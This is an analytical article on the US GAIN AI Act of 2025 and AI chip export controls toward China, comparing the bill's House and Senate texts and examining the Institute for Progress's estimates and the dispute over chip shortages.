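# The Institute for Progress and the GAIN AI Act

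## US chip export rules and what the GAIN AI Act would have required

The Guaranteeing Access and Innovation for National Artificial Intelligence (GAIN AI) Act of 2025 was a bill in the US Congress that would have required chipmakers to offer advanced AI chips to American buyers before selling them to China and other countries of concern. The Institute for Progress (IFP), a Washington think tank, backed it. The Senate included the bill in its version of the fiscal 2026 National Defense Authorization Act (NDAA), the yearly defense policy law, but Congress left it out of the final version.

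IFP is a non-partisan organization that works on innovation policy. Its stated aim is to speed up scientific, technological and industrial progress. AI is one of several fields it covers, and much of its AI work concerns compute, the computing power available for training and running AI models. That work includes the question of which chips American companies should be free to sell to China.

### How the United States controls chip exports

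A US company that wants to sell a controlled product abroad may need an export license from the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS). BIS keeps a list of products with both civilian and military uses, and whether a sale needs a license depends on the product's entry in that list, the destination and the buyer. Advanced AI chips have their own entry, 3A090.

BIS first put controls on advanced AI chips in 2022. Nvidia then designed chips for China that fell just below the limits, and in 2023 BIS closed part of this loophole with two new metrics, as the Congressional Research Service recounts in *U.S. Export Controls and China* (2025). The first is total processing performance (TPP), which is how many trillion operations a chip can do per second, multiplied by the length in bits of the numbers it works on. Chips usually run about twice as fast on numbers half as long,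 so multiplying by length keeps a maker from changing the score by quoting a different format. The second is performance density, which is TPP divided by the area of the chip in square millimeters. The density metric covers small chips that a buyer could combine in large numbers.

A chip with a TPP of 4,800 or more needs a license for export to China, whatever its density. A weaker chip needs one if its TPP is at least 2,400 and its density at least 1.6, or if its TPP is at least 1,600 and its density at least 3.2. Nvidia designed the H20 to fall below these thresholds. It performs about 148 trillion 16-bit operations per second, so its TPP is 148 × 16 = 2,368, just under 2,400, and its density is about 2.9, below the 3.2 limit that applies at that TPP. The H100, which Nvidia sells to American customers, has a TPP of almost 16,000.

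TPP measures only arithmetic. Running a finished AI model also requires moving a lot of data between the processor and its memory, which the H20 does very well, at about 4,000 gigabytes per second. In April 2025 the Trump administration told Nvidia that it would now need a license to sell the H20 in China, which stopped the sales. The administration reversed course in July, and in August BIS approved the H20 and a comparable AMD chip, the MI308, for sale in China on terms that gave the US government 15% of the proceeds. *What the GAIN AI Act could mean for chip exports*, from the AI policy publication Transformer, presents the bill as a response to that reversal. By September the administration was also considering sales of a China-specific chip from Nvidia's newer Blackwell generation.

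Opponents of the bill said it would bring back the AI Diffusion Rule, a worldwide licensing system for AI chips that BIS issued in January 2025, in the last week of the Biden administration. The rule sorted countries into three tiers. The United States and 18 close partners were exempt. Applications to export to a group including China, Russia and North Korea faced a presumption of denial. Most other countries could get chips under license, but the rule capped how much computing power each company could install in each country. The Trump administration rescinded the rule days before companies had to start complying on May 15, 2025. CSIS's *The GAIN AI Act Will Undermine the Global Competitiveness*, a commentary from a Washington think tank, argues that the bill would have revived the rule's key features. Whether that is fair depends a good deal on which text of the bill one reads.

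### The two texts, and the chips they covered

Senators Jim Banks, an Indiana Republican, and Elizabeth Warren, a Massachusetts Democrat, filed the Senate text on September 2, 2025, as an amendment to the NDAA, published in the Congressional Record as *GAIN AI Act of 2025* (2025). *“America First” for AI Chips*, by the law firm Baker Botts, lists the same certifications in the version the Senate passed that October. Representative John Moolenaar, a Michigan Republican, first offered the House a near-copy of the Senate language, which the House Rules Committee published as *GAIN AI Act of 2025* (2025). The House text is his standalone bill from that autumn, H.R. 5885, which is drafted differently and which the House Select Committee on the CCP released as *GAIN AI Act of 2025* (2025).

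Both texts would have added a new section to the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, the law behind most of BIS's powers. Both used the existing TPP and density thresholds and added a bandwidth test. A chip would also have counted as "advanced" if its memory bandwidth reached 1,400 gigabytes per second, if its bandwidth to other chips reached 1,100, or if the two together reached 1,700. The H20's memory bandwidth is almost three times the 1,400 threshold, so the bill would have covered it even though Nvidia designed it to stay below the TPP threshold.

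The House text excluded chips not designed or marketed for data centers. The Senate text had no such exclusion and would also have covered the most powerful gaming cards. The House text would also have let BIS add new technical thresholds two years after enactment, so the definition could keep up with new hardware.

The Senate text opened with a statement of congressional opinion, which has no legal force. It said that demand for AI chips far exceeded supply, that American buyers were waiting many months, and that production for embargoed countries was using up capacity. It also recommended that Commerce refuse licenses for chips with a TPP of 4,800 or more, and restrict weaker chips for as long as American buyers were waiting for those same chips. The binding provisions did not ban either group outright. H.R. 5885 omitted the statement.

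### Which countries, and whether allies were among them

The House text defined a country of concern as any country in two existing BIS groups, one for arms embargoes and one for terrorism-related and other broad embargoes, plus Hong Kong and Macau. Ryan Fedasiuk of the American Enterprise Institute, who defended the bill in *The White House Risks Squandering Its Own AI Leadership* (2025), counts China and 24 others. Brookings' *Why the GAIN AI Act would undermine US AI preeminence*, which opposes the bill, also puts the number at about two dozen. The bill also covered buyers headquartered in China or with a Chinese ultimate parent, wherever they took delivery, so it would have reached a Chinese firm's data center in Malaysia.

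The Senate text set its rules by destination. It covered countries under a "comprehensive United States arms embargo", without listing them. It also gave "country of concern" its own, narrower definition, a country that the Director of National Intelligence assesses is hosting, or intends to host, a military or intelligence facility associated with an embargoed country. That definition could have included some American partners, such as Djibouti, which hosts a Chinese naval base and a large American one.

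Accounts of how the bill would affect allies conflicted. Tom's Hardware's *U.S. legislators want Nvidia to give American buyers first option* reported that American buyers would go ahead of customers in allied countries too. Americans for Responsible Innovation (2025), an advocacy group that campaigned for the bill, wrote to Senate leaders that it would not restrict exports to partners and allies.

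The advocates were right about the priority rule. Neither the House nor the Senate text gave Americans first refusal over buyers in allied countries such as Japan or Germany, except that the House text did so when the buyer was a subsidiary of a Chinese company. But "no restrictions" is too strong for the Senate text, which separately required a license to export advanced chips to any country outside three of BIS's groups of partner states. Those groups include Japan, Germany and Taiwan but not the United Arab Emirates, Saudi Arabia or the Philippines. Gulf buyers already needed a license for the strongest chips, but the requirement would have been new for the Philippines, a treaty ally. These licenses would not have required sellers to offer the chips to Americans first, and the text set no limit on quantities.

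The comparison with the Diffusion Rule has some merit for the Senate text, which would also have required licenses worldwide and exempted a list of friendly countries. It has very little merit for H.R. 5885, which would have required licenses only for buyers tied to countries of concern and, as described below, would have removed some existing requirements for everyone else.

### First refusal, backlog and price

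Under the Senate text, a chipmaker that decided to sell chips to a buyer in China, for example, would have had to post a notice visible to American buyers with the terms of the sale, including price and quantity. American buyers would then have had at least 15 business days to request some or all of the chips on the same terms, and the chipmaker would have had to give them priority. BIS would have run an online portal for the notices and requests, with procedures for combining small requests until they matched the full quantity on offer.

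The House text kept the principle but changed the procedure. It set the notice period at 15 days instead of 15 business days. An American buyer who requested chips then had 15 business days to take "material steps" toward completing the purchase. BIS was to write rules for when the chipmaker could proceed with the foreign sale because an American request had expired or was not made in good faith. After consulting the public, BIS was also to decide how much the notice had to disclose. If several American buyers came forward, no federal official could choose among them.

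First refusal was only part of what the chipmaker had to certify. In both texts it also had to state that:

- it had no current backlog of American requests for the chip or for a comparable one;
- it could not foresee that the sale would create such a backlog, or reduce production capacity for American customers;
- it was not giving foreign buyers a better price or better terms than American ones.

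The Senate text left "backlog" undefined and put no time limit on what the chipmaker had to foresee. BIS would have had to supply the metrics within 90 days. On a strict reading, one unfilled American order might have counted as a backlog. The House text defined a backlog as a documented request that the chipmaker could not fill within commercially standard lead times, so the usual wait of some months for a new chip did not count. Such a request could be, for example, a purchase order or a formal request stating quantity, price and delivery time. The chipmaker had to look 12 months beyond the export and base its judgment on the material information it had, including what it told investors. A chief executive's statement to shareholders that the company's chips had sold out could therefore weigh against it.

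"Comparable" remained vague in both texts. If an H200, a stronger chip of the same Hopper generation, counted as comparable to an H20, unfilled American orders for H200s could block H20 sales to China. In November, Banks introduced a standalone bill, S. 3150, published by the U.S. Senate as *GAIN AI Act of 2025* (2025), which defined a comparable chip as one that used a substantially similar production process, infrastructure or supply. S. 3150 otherwise followed the House text closely, but it restored the 15 business days. It also specified that chipmakers need not publish customers' names, contract terms, delivery schedules or prices, so American buyers would have learned much less from a notice than under the September text.

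The texts created one mandatory ground for refusal, requiring BIS to deny any application that lacked the certification. The certification was the chipmaker's own statement, backed by record-keeping rules and by penalties for misrepresenting or concealing material facts. Neither text obliged BIS to approve an application that included a complete certification. BIS could still have refused it on national security grounds, as it can today. It could also have approved it, which is why Fedasiuk points out that the bill did not stop China from buying American chips.

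### The exemption for trusted United States persons

H.R. 5885 also offered something to American cloud companies, and the September Senate text had no equivalent. A company that BIS designated a "trusted United States person" could ship advanced chips to its own data centers abroad without certain licenses that the export regulations otherwise require. The destination could not be a country of concern, and the chips had to stay under the company's ownership and control once they were running. To qualify, a company had to meet four conditions:

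- physical security, cybersecurity and other measures to prevent smuggling or diversion;
- no more than half of its total computing power in covered chips, measured in TPP, outside the United States;
- no more than 10 percent of its ultimate ownership in the hands of entities based in, or doing most of their business in, countries of concern;
- a yearly audit or attestation.

Fedasiuk thinks the large cloud companies were mostly doing these things already, and expects the exemption would have removed much of the licensing delay for American data centers in places like Abu Dhabi, Riyadh and Singapore. He describes the exemption as lifting the regional stability controls in section 742.6 of the regulations, but H.R. 5885 and S. 3150 both cite section 742.4, which covers national security controls. The license requirement for AI chips comes mainly from 742.6, so the exemption might have done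 less than its supporters expected unless Congress corrected the reference.

S. 3150 kept the exemption and added a preference for companies that buy chips and components from factories supporting the revival of American chipmaking.

### A hypothetical sale of 10,000 H20s

In a hypothetical case, a chipmaker wants to sell 10,000 H20s to a cloud company in China, and an American startup asks for 2,000 of them. The H20 meets the bandwidth test and China is a covered country in both texts, so the chipmaker would have to go through the whole procedure.

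| | Senate text (September 2025) | House text (H.R. 5885) |
|---|---|---|
| Notice | The chipmaker posts the planned sale with its price and the quantity, 10,000 | The chipmaker gives public notice; BIS's rules settle the details |
| The startup's request | It has at least 15 business days to ask for 2,000 on the posted terms | It has at least 15 days to inquire, and must ask for the 2,000 on the terms offered |
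| Completing the purchase | No deadline in the text | The startup must take material steps within 15 business days of its request |
| If the startup drops out | Not addressed; BIS would have to deal with it in guidance | The chipmaker may offer all 10,000 to the Chinese buyer again, on conditions that BIS sets |
| If the startup buys | 2,000 chips go to the startup | 2,000 chips go to the startup |

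The startup's request does not by itself block the sale of the remaining 8,000 chips, since both texts let an American buyer take part of a lot. The chipmaker can apply for a license to export them if it can truthfully make the other certifications, and BIS then decides as it would on any application.

Suppose a second American company ordered 3,000 H200s some time ago and is still waiting. It doesn't want H20s, so it never answers the notice. If BIS treats the H200 as comparable, this order looks like a backlog under the Senate text, and the chipmaker cannot certify. All 8,000 chips stay out of China until the chipmaker fills the order, even though no American buyer wants them. Under the House text, the result depends on the delivery date. If 3,000 H200s normally take nine months to arrive and the company has waited six, there is no backlog. If the chipmaker cannot deliver within the nine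 months, there is a backlog, and the sale to China stops under this text too.

In this example, the right of first refusal redirected 2,000 chips, and the backlog certification could hold up the other 8,000. The bill would have come close to banning sales to China if American orders regularly ran late, but if chips were plentiful, the seller would have faced a few weeks' delay and some paperwork.

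## The Institute for Progress's case for putting US buyers first

### Arguments, but no known endorsement

IFP supported the GAIN AI Act through argument, but is not known to have endorsed the bill by name or signed a letter supporting it. It published two long reports on chip sales to China, Adamson, Khan and colleagues' *Should the US Sell Blackwell Chips to China?* (2025) in October and the Institute for Progress' *Should the US Sell Hopper Chips to China?* (2025) in December. Neither mentions the GAIN AI Act, though the October report names another bill, the Chip Security Act, as an example of how to stop smuggling.

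Other groups ran the public campaign. Brad Carson of Americans for Responsible Innovation and Oren Cass of the think tank American Compass signed the September 9 letter to Senate leaders. A second letter went to congressional leaders in the last week of October, days after IFP's first report. MacKenzie, in *National Security Leaders Urge Congress to Pass GAIN AI Act*, names six of its signers, including former deputy national security adviser Matt Pottinger, and identifies none of them with IFP. The list is partial, so someone from IFP may have signed. The November press release for S. 3150, *Senator Banks Introduces GAIN AI Act* (Office of Senator Jim Banks, 2025), lists five other senators as cosponsors and no outside groups.

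IFP's staff also spoke about the chips rather than the bill. *Nvidia Blackwell Chip Sales to China Would End US AI Lead* quotes Tim Fist, IFP's director of emerging technology policy, as saying that selling China meaningful quantities of the B30A, a cut-down chip of Nvidia's Blackwell generation, would be "functionally ending the export control regime". Georgia Adamson and Saif Khan discussed their report on a CSIS podcast, *What Sales of Nvidia's Blackwell Chip to China Would Mean*. Others connected the chips to the bill. *Please Do Not Sell B30A Chips to China* includes a comment from Michael Sobolik of the Hudson Institute, who called the B30A question the reason the bill was so important. David Feith, who signed the October letter, later used IFP's estimates of Huawei's output in Senate testimony (Feith (2026) covers the gap between Chinese and American chips).

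IFP backed the bill only in a loose sense, by supplying numbers and an argument that its supporters could use. It did not visibly join their campaign.

### The B30A and the price of a matching cluster

In October 2025 the administration was considering whether to let Nvidia sell the B30A to China. Nvidia had not published the chip's specifications, so Adamson and colleagues relied on press reports that it would have half the performance of the B300, Nvidia's flagship, at about half the price. That implies a TPP of about 30,000, more than 12 times the H20's. They also put the B30A at more than 18 times the export threshold, using the threshold of 1,600 that applies to very dense chips. The B30A would be about six times the limit of 4,800 that applies at any density.

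For Chinese buyers, the B30A would have been a huge step up from the H20 for training new models, which depends mostly on arithmetic. The gain for running finished models would have been much smaller, because the B30A's expected memory bandwidth is about the same as the H20's.

AI companies train models on large clusters of connected chips, so a weaker chip is less of a handicap if it is also cheap. Matching a B300 cluster takes twice as many B30As. Adamson and colleagues estimate that a B30A server costs 55% as much as a B300 server, so two of them cost 1.1 times as much as one. Networking costs double along with the number of chips. Energy costs fall to about 0.8 times, because a B300 server draws an estimated 2.4 times as much power as a B30A server. In a typical cluster, servers make up 71% of the cost, networking 19% and energy 10%, which gives:

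0.71 × 1.1 + 0.19 × 2 + 0.10 × 0.8 = 1.24

The report rounds this to about 20% extra, which its authors think Chinese state subsidies could easily cover. The estimate is rough because no B30A server was on sale, so they had to infer its price and power draw from those of H20 and H200 servers.

### How far the American lead would shrink

Adamson and colleagues then estimate how much new computing power each country would acquire in 2026, counted in B300-equivalents. They assume that US companies produce 6.89 million B300-equivalents and Chinese companies 167,000. Of the American chips that do not go to China, US buyers get 75% and buyers in partner countries get 25%. With no exports to China and no smuggling, US buyers therefore get 5.17 million, 31 times as much as China.

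The other eight scenarios vary how many American chips China obtains, and whether chipmakers can produce more to meet the extra demand.

| Scenario | What China obtains | US advantage if supply can grow | US advantage if supply is fixed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ban, no smuggling | No American chips | 31 times | 31 times |
| Ban, some smuggling | 4% of planned US output | 11.7 times | 11.2 times |
| Conservative exports | 26% of Nvidia's planned output | 4.0 times | 3.3 times |
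| Baseline exports | 45% of Nvidia's planned output | 2.4 times | 1.7 times |
| Aggressive exports | 45% of all US companies' planned output | 1.6 times | China leads by 1.1 times |

The smuggling figure is extrapolated from an estimate that smugglers brought 140,000 chips into China in 2024. The 26% is China's share of Nvidia's revenue before the 2022 controls. The 45% is based on the assumption that Chinese companies would stockpile chips as they stockpiled chipmaking tools in 2024, when several toolmakers earned well over 40% of their revenue in China. The aggressive scenario applies the same assumption to companies such as Google and Amazon, which normally rent out their chips and would have to start selling them to China or build large data centers there. In the report's text, China buys 31% of planned output in the version of that scenario where supply grows, but the result of 1.6 is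 correct only if China buys 45% of planned output, which is 31% of the enlarged total.

Both production figures are uncertain. Adamson and colleagues base the American figure on the assumptions that the installed stock of Nvidia chips grows 2.3 times during 2026 and that Nvidia keeps its 63% share of the packaging capacity that nearly all US AI chips need. For the Chinese figure, they average two estimates of Huawei's output, 62,000 and 160,000, and add 50% for other Chinese designers. The American lead of 31 times would fall to about 22 times with the higher Huawei estimate and rise to about 56 times with the lower one. The choice of estimate barely affects the export scenarios, because most of China's new computing power in them comes from American chips.

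Those scenarios also require Beijing to let its companies buy the chips. Chinese regulators had just barred purchases of the H20, but Adamson and colleagues expected such restrictions to end soon or loosen.

### Why a chip for China can cost an American buyer one

The fixed-supply column gives the reasoning behind the bill. An AI chip combines processor dies, the pieces of silicon that do the arithmetic, with stacks of fast memory called high-bandwidth memory (HBM). A specialized factory step called advanced packaging joins them side by side. Nvidia's chips for Chinese and American customers need the same kinds of silicon, memory and packaging. If suppliers are already producing all they can, Nvidia can make more of one chip only by making fewer of the other.

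A B300 contains two dies and eight HBM stacks, and a B30A reportedly contains one die and four stacks. A million B30As would take a million dies and four million stacks, enough for 500,000 B300s. Under IFP's 75/25 split, US buyers would lose 375,000 B300s and buyers in partner countries would lose 125,000. If suppliers could instead make an additional million dies and four million stacks, China could get the B30As without other buyers losing any chips.

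A chipmaker short of parts might not want to make this trade. At the prices Adamson and colleagues cite, $22,500 for a B30A and $53,000 for a B300, the million B30As would bring in $22.5 billion and the 500,000 B300s would bring in $26.5 billion. The Institute for Progress argues in its December report that American chipmakers value a foothold in China, and points out that Nvidia accepted lower margins to sell the H20 there. If that is right, market forces alone would not always lead chipmakers to put American buyers first.

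Adamson and colleagues also count supply as fixed in a case unrelated to factories. Chinese customers who rent computing power from American cloud companies might leave once they can buy their own chips, and the cloud companies would then need fewer chips. A right of first refusal would not help, because no American buyer would be waiting for the chips.

The chips that US buyers lose to China explain only a small part of the shrinking American lead. In the conservative scenario, China buys about 1.13 million B300-equivalents, which raises its total almost eightfold, from 167,000 to about 1.3 million. With fixed supply, US buyers end up with 4.32 million instead of 5.17 million, or 16% fewer. China's gain alone cuts the American lead from 31 times China's total to 4.0 times, and the US loss cuts it further to 3.3 times.

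Americans for Responsible Innovation applied the fixed-supply argument directly to the bill and treated the shortage as a fact. It added in its letter that the bill would cost chipmakers little if there were no shortage, because they could fill American orders and then export. Gregory Allen of CSIS told Transformer that any chips Nvidia would have sold to China since 2022 would have left fewer for customers elsewhere. IFP wrote more cautiously that exports "could" reduce the supply for American and allied customers if manufacturers reached capacity limits, and it modeled the case where they did not.

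### The December estimates for the H200

By December the administration had decided against selling Blackwell chips to China and was considering whether to sell the H200. The Institute for Progress called the H200 almost six times as powerful as the H20, but the processing speeds in its appendix (1,979 and 296 trillion 8-bit operations per second) give a ratio of 6.7. A Chinese lab would pay about 50% more for an H200 training cluster than an American lab would pay for an equivalent B300 cluster. For running models, the American lab would get one to five times as much performance per dollar, depending on the task.

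The lead is harder to estimate here because Blackwell chips can calculate with 4-bit numbers and Hopper chips cannot. A B300 runs three times as fast on 4-bit numbers as on 8-bit ones, but the shorter numbers cause more errors, and industry experts told IFP that AI companies were not yet using the extra speed for training. IFP therefore gives two sets of figures. With no exports and no smuggling, the US lead in new computing power for 2026 is 21-fold at 8 bits. If American companies could fully use 4-bit arithmetic, the lead would be 49-fold, because about 70% of US output would count triple, multiplying the American total by 2.4.

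With unrestricted H200 sales, the American lead falls to between 4.0 and 1.3 times at 8 bits, or between 6.7 and 2.1 times at 4 bits. The report's summary gives an overall range of 6.7 to 1.2, although the lowest figure in the main text is 1.3. The main text also mistakenly gives the range of 4.0 to 1.3 for companies that use 4-bit arithmetic at scale. That range must be for companies that do not, because 4-bit arithmetic widens the American lead.

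These figures assume that the US government sets no limit on quantity. According to the Carnegie Endowment (2025), IFP expected China to buy more than 2 million chips within a year without a limit. Carnegie considers the number of chips the main issue, since a few hundred thousand H200-class chips would matter far less than several million.

The fixed-supply argument also applies to the H200, which uses the same type of memory as Blackwell chips, similar packaging and a similar manufacturing process. A wafer, the silicon disc from which a factory cuts dies, yields less computing power when made into H200s than into Blackwells, so switching production to H200s would also reduce the world's total computing power. But Blackwells probably earn more per wafer, so IFP thought chipmakers were less likely to divert a large share of their capacity to H200s than to B30As.

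### Exports to other countries

The Institute for Progress (IFP) favors exporting American AI to partner countries. In a report on the American AI Exports Program, a federal effort to promote packages of American AI technology abroad, IFP recommends that the government count US-operated cloud services as eligible exports. Foreign customers could then rent computing power from an American company, which would keep control of the chips. The exemption for trusted United States persons in H.R. 5885 takes a similar approach.

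This preference is also part of IFP's case against selling to China. In its December report, IFP warns that if H200 sales exceeded Chinese demand, Chinese cloud companies could use the surplus to win foreign customers from their American competitors.

### Where IFP's position and the bill differ

In its reports, IFP argues for keeping powerful chips out of China even if no American buyer is waiting for them. The GAIN AI Act would have let chipmakers apply to sell such chips to China once they had met American demand.

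If supply is fixed, the two positions lead to much the same result. IFP describes parts that the H200 and Blackwells share, which suggests that BIS would have had good reason to treat the chips as comparable under S. 3150. Overdue American orders for Blackwells could then have blocked H200 sales to China.

If supply can grow, they differ a lot, because BIS could have approved sales by a chipmaker with no American backlog. In IFP's conservative B30A scenario, those sales would still have cut the American lead from 31 times to 4.0 times. The bill would have protected American buyers' supply without requiring BIS to stop China from getting more chips.

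The September text in the Congressional Record opened with a non-binding statement that came closer to IFP's view. The statement recommended license denials that would have ruled out both the B30A and the H200.

For the longer term, IFP wants the United States and its allies to stop China from expanding its own chip production. Adamson and colleagues recommend barring sales to China of all deep ultraviolet immersion lithography machines, which print the fine circuit patterns on advanced chips. They also recommend checking more strictly who buys HBM. The GAIN AI Act covered only finished chips and products containing them, so it would not have affected sales of the machines or HBM.

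## The case against the bill and the evidence on the disputed points

### Nvidia's statements

Nvidia made its case in three statements in the first week of September 2025. The first was a September 2 post on X responding to reports that its older H100 and H200 chips had sold out. Nvidia wrote that it had enough of both to fill every order without delay, and that selling the H20 had "no impact" on its ability to supply other products (the full text is in TipRanks' *Nvidia says rumors of sold out chips categorically false*).

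Two days later Nvidia sent a comment to Tom's Hardware, which published *'Doomer science fiction': Nvidia blasts proposed US bill* (2025). Nvidia called the AI Diffusion Rule a self-defeating policy that nobody should revive. It also said its foreign sales took nothing away from American customers and expanded the market for many American businesses.

On September 5, Nvidia criticized the bill itself. "We never deprive American customers in order to serve the rest of the world," a spokesperson said in a statement also quoted in Gizmodo's *Nvidia Is Not Happy With the Gain AI Act, Says As Much*. Nvidia said the bill tried to solve "a problem that does not exist" and would restrict competition in any industry that uses mainstream computing chips. The objection about mainstream chips has some merit against the September Senate text, which covered some gaming cards, but much less against H.R.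 5885, which did not.

### Brookings, CSIS and David Sacks

Brookings objects to the right of first refusal because a Chinese company negotiating with Nvidia would know that an American buyer could take the chips at the last minute, and so would have less reason to negotiate. Brookings also expects the public notices to push down the price of American chips worldwide, because foreign chipmakers could use the disclosed terms in their own negotiations.

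The first effect is plausible, though probably weak while Chinese buyers have few other suppliers. The second depends on what the notices disclose. S. 3150, introduced about a month before Brookings published, let chipmakers keep prices and contract terms confidential. Nvidia would also not lose revenue on a sale that an American buyer took over, since that buyer would have to match the terms.

Brookings makes a better point about the 12-month forecast in the backlog certification. A chipmaker's deliveries depend on factories it does not own, and if a backlog appeared unexpectedly, officials might decide with hindsight that the company should have predicted it. The House text reduced this risk by basing the judgment on what the chipmaker knew at the time, but it still left room to argue about what counts as a "commercially standard" lead time.

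In the CSIS commentary, the trade lawyer Thomas Howell focuses on competitiveness. He argues that chipmakers need foreign revenue, capital and partners to develop their next products, and that controls push foreign customers to design their systems without American technology. He also calls the bill protectionist because it would ration weaker chips that China could otherwise buy freely. This overstates China's access, since the H20 already needed a license. But Howell is right that the first-refusal rule depended on whether Americans wanted a chip, not on how dangerous it would be in Chinese hands.

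David Sacks, the White House adviser on AI, judged export controls by whether they helped the American "tech stack" (chips and the software and services built on them) dominate the world. Howell quotes him warning against a future in which developing countries run on Huawei's computing systems and models from the Chinese company DeepSeek. Sacks thought the Biden administration had wrongly assumed that China could not make enough chips to export. If he was right, licensing delays would give Huawei time to win customers. According to Transformer, he also thought keeping Chinese companies dependent on American chips mattered more than limiting sales to them.

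### Who stood to gain

Nvidia had an interest in defeating the bill because China had been a large market for the company before the 2022 controls. The Semiconductor Industry Association also lobbied against the bill.

The Wall Street Journal reported in November 2025 that Microsoft and Amazon supported the bill. Both buy huge numbers of Nvidia chips, so they would have gained from first refusal, and the House text would have made it easier for them to equip data centers abroad. They also design their own AI chips, Microsoft's Maia and Amazon's Trainium, which compete with Nvidia's for production capacity at TSMC, the Taiwanese company that manufactures most of the world's advanced chips. IFP's *When Do More AI Chips for China Mean Fewer* (2026) points out that if Nvidia booked extra capacity to make chips for China, Maia and Trainium could be among the products that lost capacity. Brookings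 criticized the bill even though it lists both companies as donors.

Transformer found in autumn 2025 that none of the leading AI developers had published a formal statement on the bill, although Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, openly supported export controls in general. Chris MacKenzie of Americans for Responsible Innovation attributed the silence to fear that Nvidia would move critics to the back of the line for chips. MacKenzie, who was campaigning for the bill, gave no example of Nvidia doing this.

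### Did American buyers face a shortage?

On an earnings call in late August 2025, Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, described industry "buzz" that everything had sold out, including the H100 and H200. About a week later, Nvidia denied a shortage in a post. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia says its H100/H200 GPUs are not sold out* (2025) treats the two statements as contradictory.

The technology policy analyst Paul Triolo distinguishes demand for renting chips in the cloud from Nvidia's capacity to supply new ones. A startup that rents needs a chip that a cloud company has already installed and powered, so cloud companies can have every H200 rented out while Nvidia still has some in stock. Triolo also thinks waits of several months may be normal for advanced chips, in which case a waiting list alone would not prove a shortage.

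Later figures support Nvidia on the older chips. By IFP's count, recorded sales of the H100 and H200 fell from 791,000 in the third quarter of 2024 to 127,000 a year later, and to 23,000 in the fourth quarter of 2025. Nvidia had about 700,000 unsold H200s by the end of that year. IFP, which had argued against selling the H200 to China, found only weak public evidence that exporting this stock would deprive American buyers.

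It could not rule this out, because Chinese customers were reportedly paying about $27,000 per chip, while online prices in the United States were $30,000 to $34,000. Some American buyers might have wanted H200s at the Chinese price, though large cloud companies may already have been paying less. The bill's right of first refusal would have answered the question by offering American buyers the chips at the Chinese price.

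Blackwell chips were much harder to get. In its September post, Nvidia promised prompt delivery only of the H100 and H200. In October Nvidia reported $500 billion in expected orders for Blackwell and its successor, Rubin, over 2025 and 2026, and in November Huang told investors that cloud chips had sold out. Customers order years ahead, so a large order book is weak evidence of a shortage. The suppliers' statements are stronger evidence. TSMC's chief executive, C. C. Wei, said, also in November, that demand for its advanced production was about three times what it could make. In December the memory maker Micron said it could meet only half to two-thirds of customers' demand.

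The opponents' best evidence was about electricity. Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, said in July 2025 that the country had more than enough chips for the next couple of years. Brookings quotes Amazon's Andy Jassy and Microsoft's Amy Hood, both speaking that October, as saying that electricity was a tighter limit than chips. If an American company lacks the electricity to run a chip, it loses little when that chip goes to China.

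*American AI Companies Can’t Get Enough Chips*, published in May 2026 by the think tank Center for a New American Security (CNAS), agrees that power was the most common constraint in 2024 and 2025 but finds that chip production became the tighter constraint in 2026. TSMC's lines for the most advanced AI chips had been running at or above their planned capacity since late 2025, and the company reportedly turned down requests for more capacity from Nvidia and Broadcom. Renting an H100 cost more than it had several years earlier, although older chips normally get cheaper. Jassy said in February that Amazon could grow faster if it had all the supply it could take.

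Supply could not catch up quickly because a new chip factory takes two to four years to build. TSMC and the big memory makers had also invested less in 2023 and 2024 than in 2022, after pandemic-era orders turned out to exceed real demand. In April 2026 Wei did not expect supply to meet demand until 2027.

CNAS thanks IFP's Georgia Adamson and Tim Fist for feedback and cites their work on the H200, so it is not an entirely independent source. But most of its evidence on supply comes from manufacturers, their customers and market analysts. Some of the companies' executives had reasons to talk up demand, though TSMC had little reason to publicize that it was turning customers away.

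The clearest test of whether chips for China displace chips for other buyers came in March 2026. Nvidia had made about 250,000 new H200s for Chinese customers since January, then stopped while it waited for Beijing to approve imports. It reportedly moved the TSMC capacity to Rubin chips, which OpenAI, Google and others had ordered. This supports Gregory Allen's argument that chips made for China leave fewer for other buyers. It also undercuts Nvidia's general claim that foreign sales take nothing from Americans, at least when Nvidia has to make new chips to fill foreign orders.

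IFP estimates the largest possible loss. An H200 uses six stacks of high-bandwidth memory, and a B200, a Blackwell chip, uses eight of the same type, so the memory for 100,000 H200s would be enough for 75,000 B200s. Each B200 has about 2.3 times the processing power of an H200, so American buyers would give up 0.75 × 2.3, or about 1.7, times the computing power that China gained. The calculation assumes that memory makers cannot increase supply at all and that Nvidia would otherwise use the memory for B200s.

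The actual loss so far may be much smaller. In November 2026 Nvidia disclosed that it had sold $2.4 billion of chips to China in its latest quarter and had since stopped shipping, according to AsiaOne's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026). At $27,000 each, that is about 90,000 H200s. IFP had estimated in March that Nvidia had about 950,000 in stock, including the chips made for China that year, so Nvidia could have filled these orders without making any more.

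Nvidia was therefore probably right about the H100 and H200 in September 2025, and the bill's supporters were right about newly made chips in 2026. Nobody outside the companies can tell how many American orders, if any, the H20 sales delayed in 2025. Nvidia's denial could be true of H20s it had already built. Brian McGrail of the Center for AI Safety Action Fund doubted it was true of new ones, because Nvidia could use the same factories to make Blackwells.

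The 2026 shortage also shows how strict the bill could have become. A January 2026 BIS rule requires a similar certification for H200 sales, and CNAS doubts that any company could credibly make that certification while all AI chips draw on the same limited capacity. H.R. 5885 defined a backlog more narrowly and might have been more lenient, because companies in a long shortage could argue that long waits had become commercially standard.

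### Do sales to China hold back Huawei?

Critics argue that Chinese companies that can buy Nvidia chips keep writing programs for CUDA, Nvidia's software platform. If they cannot, they buy from Huawei, which then has more money to develop better chips and more developers improving its own platform. Critics say this eventually allows Huawei to compete abroad. Tom's Hardware's *Huawei braces for $12 billion in AI chip revenue* (2026) reports that by May 2026 Huang was saying that US policy had "largely backfired" and that Nvidia's share of the Chinese market had fallen to zero.

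The Institute for Progress replied in December 2025 that American sales would not displace chips from Huawei and other Chinese companies, because those companies made so few. It estimated China's output at 1 to 4% of US production in 2025 and 1 to 2% in 2026. Chinese demand was far larger, so customers would buy Nvidia's chips on top of everything Huawei could make. Beijing could also guarantee Huawei a market by restricting imports, as it had done with the H20.

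Others responded to the argument about software and dependence. CNAS (2025) contrasted chips with electricity, because a chipmaker gives up control of a chip when it sells it, whereas a utility keeps control of the supply. Chinese developers can use CUDA today and later run Chinese software on the same hardware. Feith (2026), in *AI and the American Dream*, pointed out that China had come to lead in solar panels, batteries and electric vehicles even though no comparable American controls had pushed it to do so.

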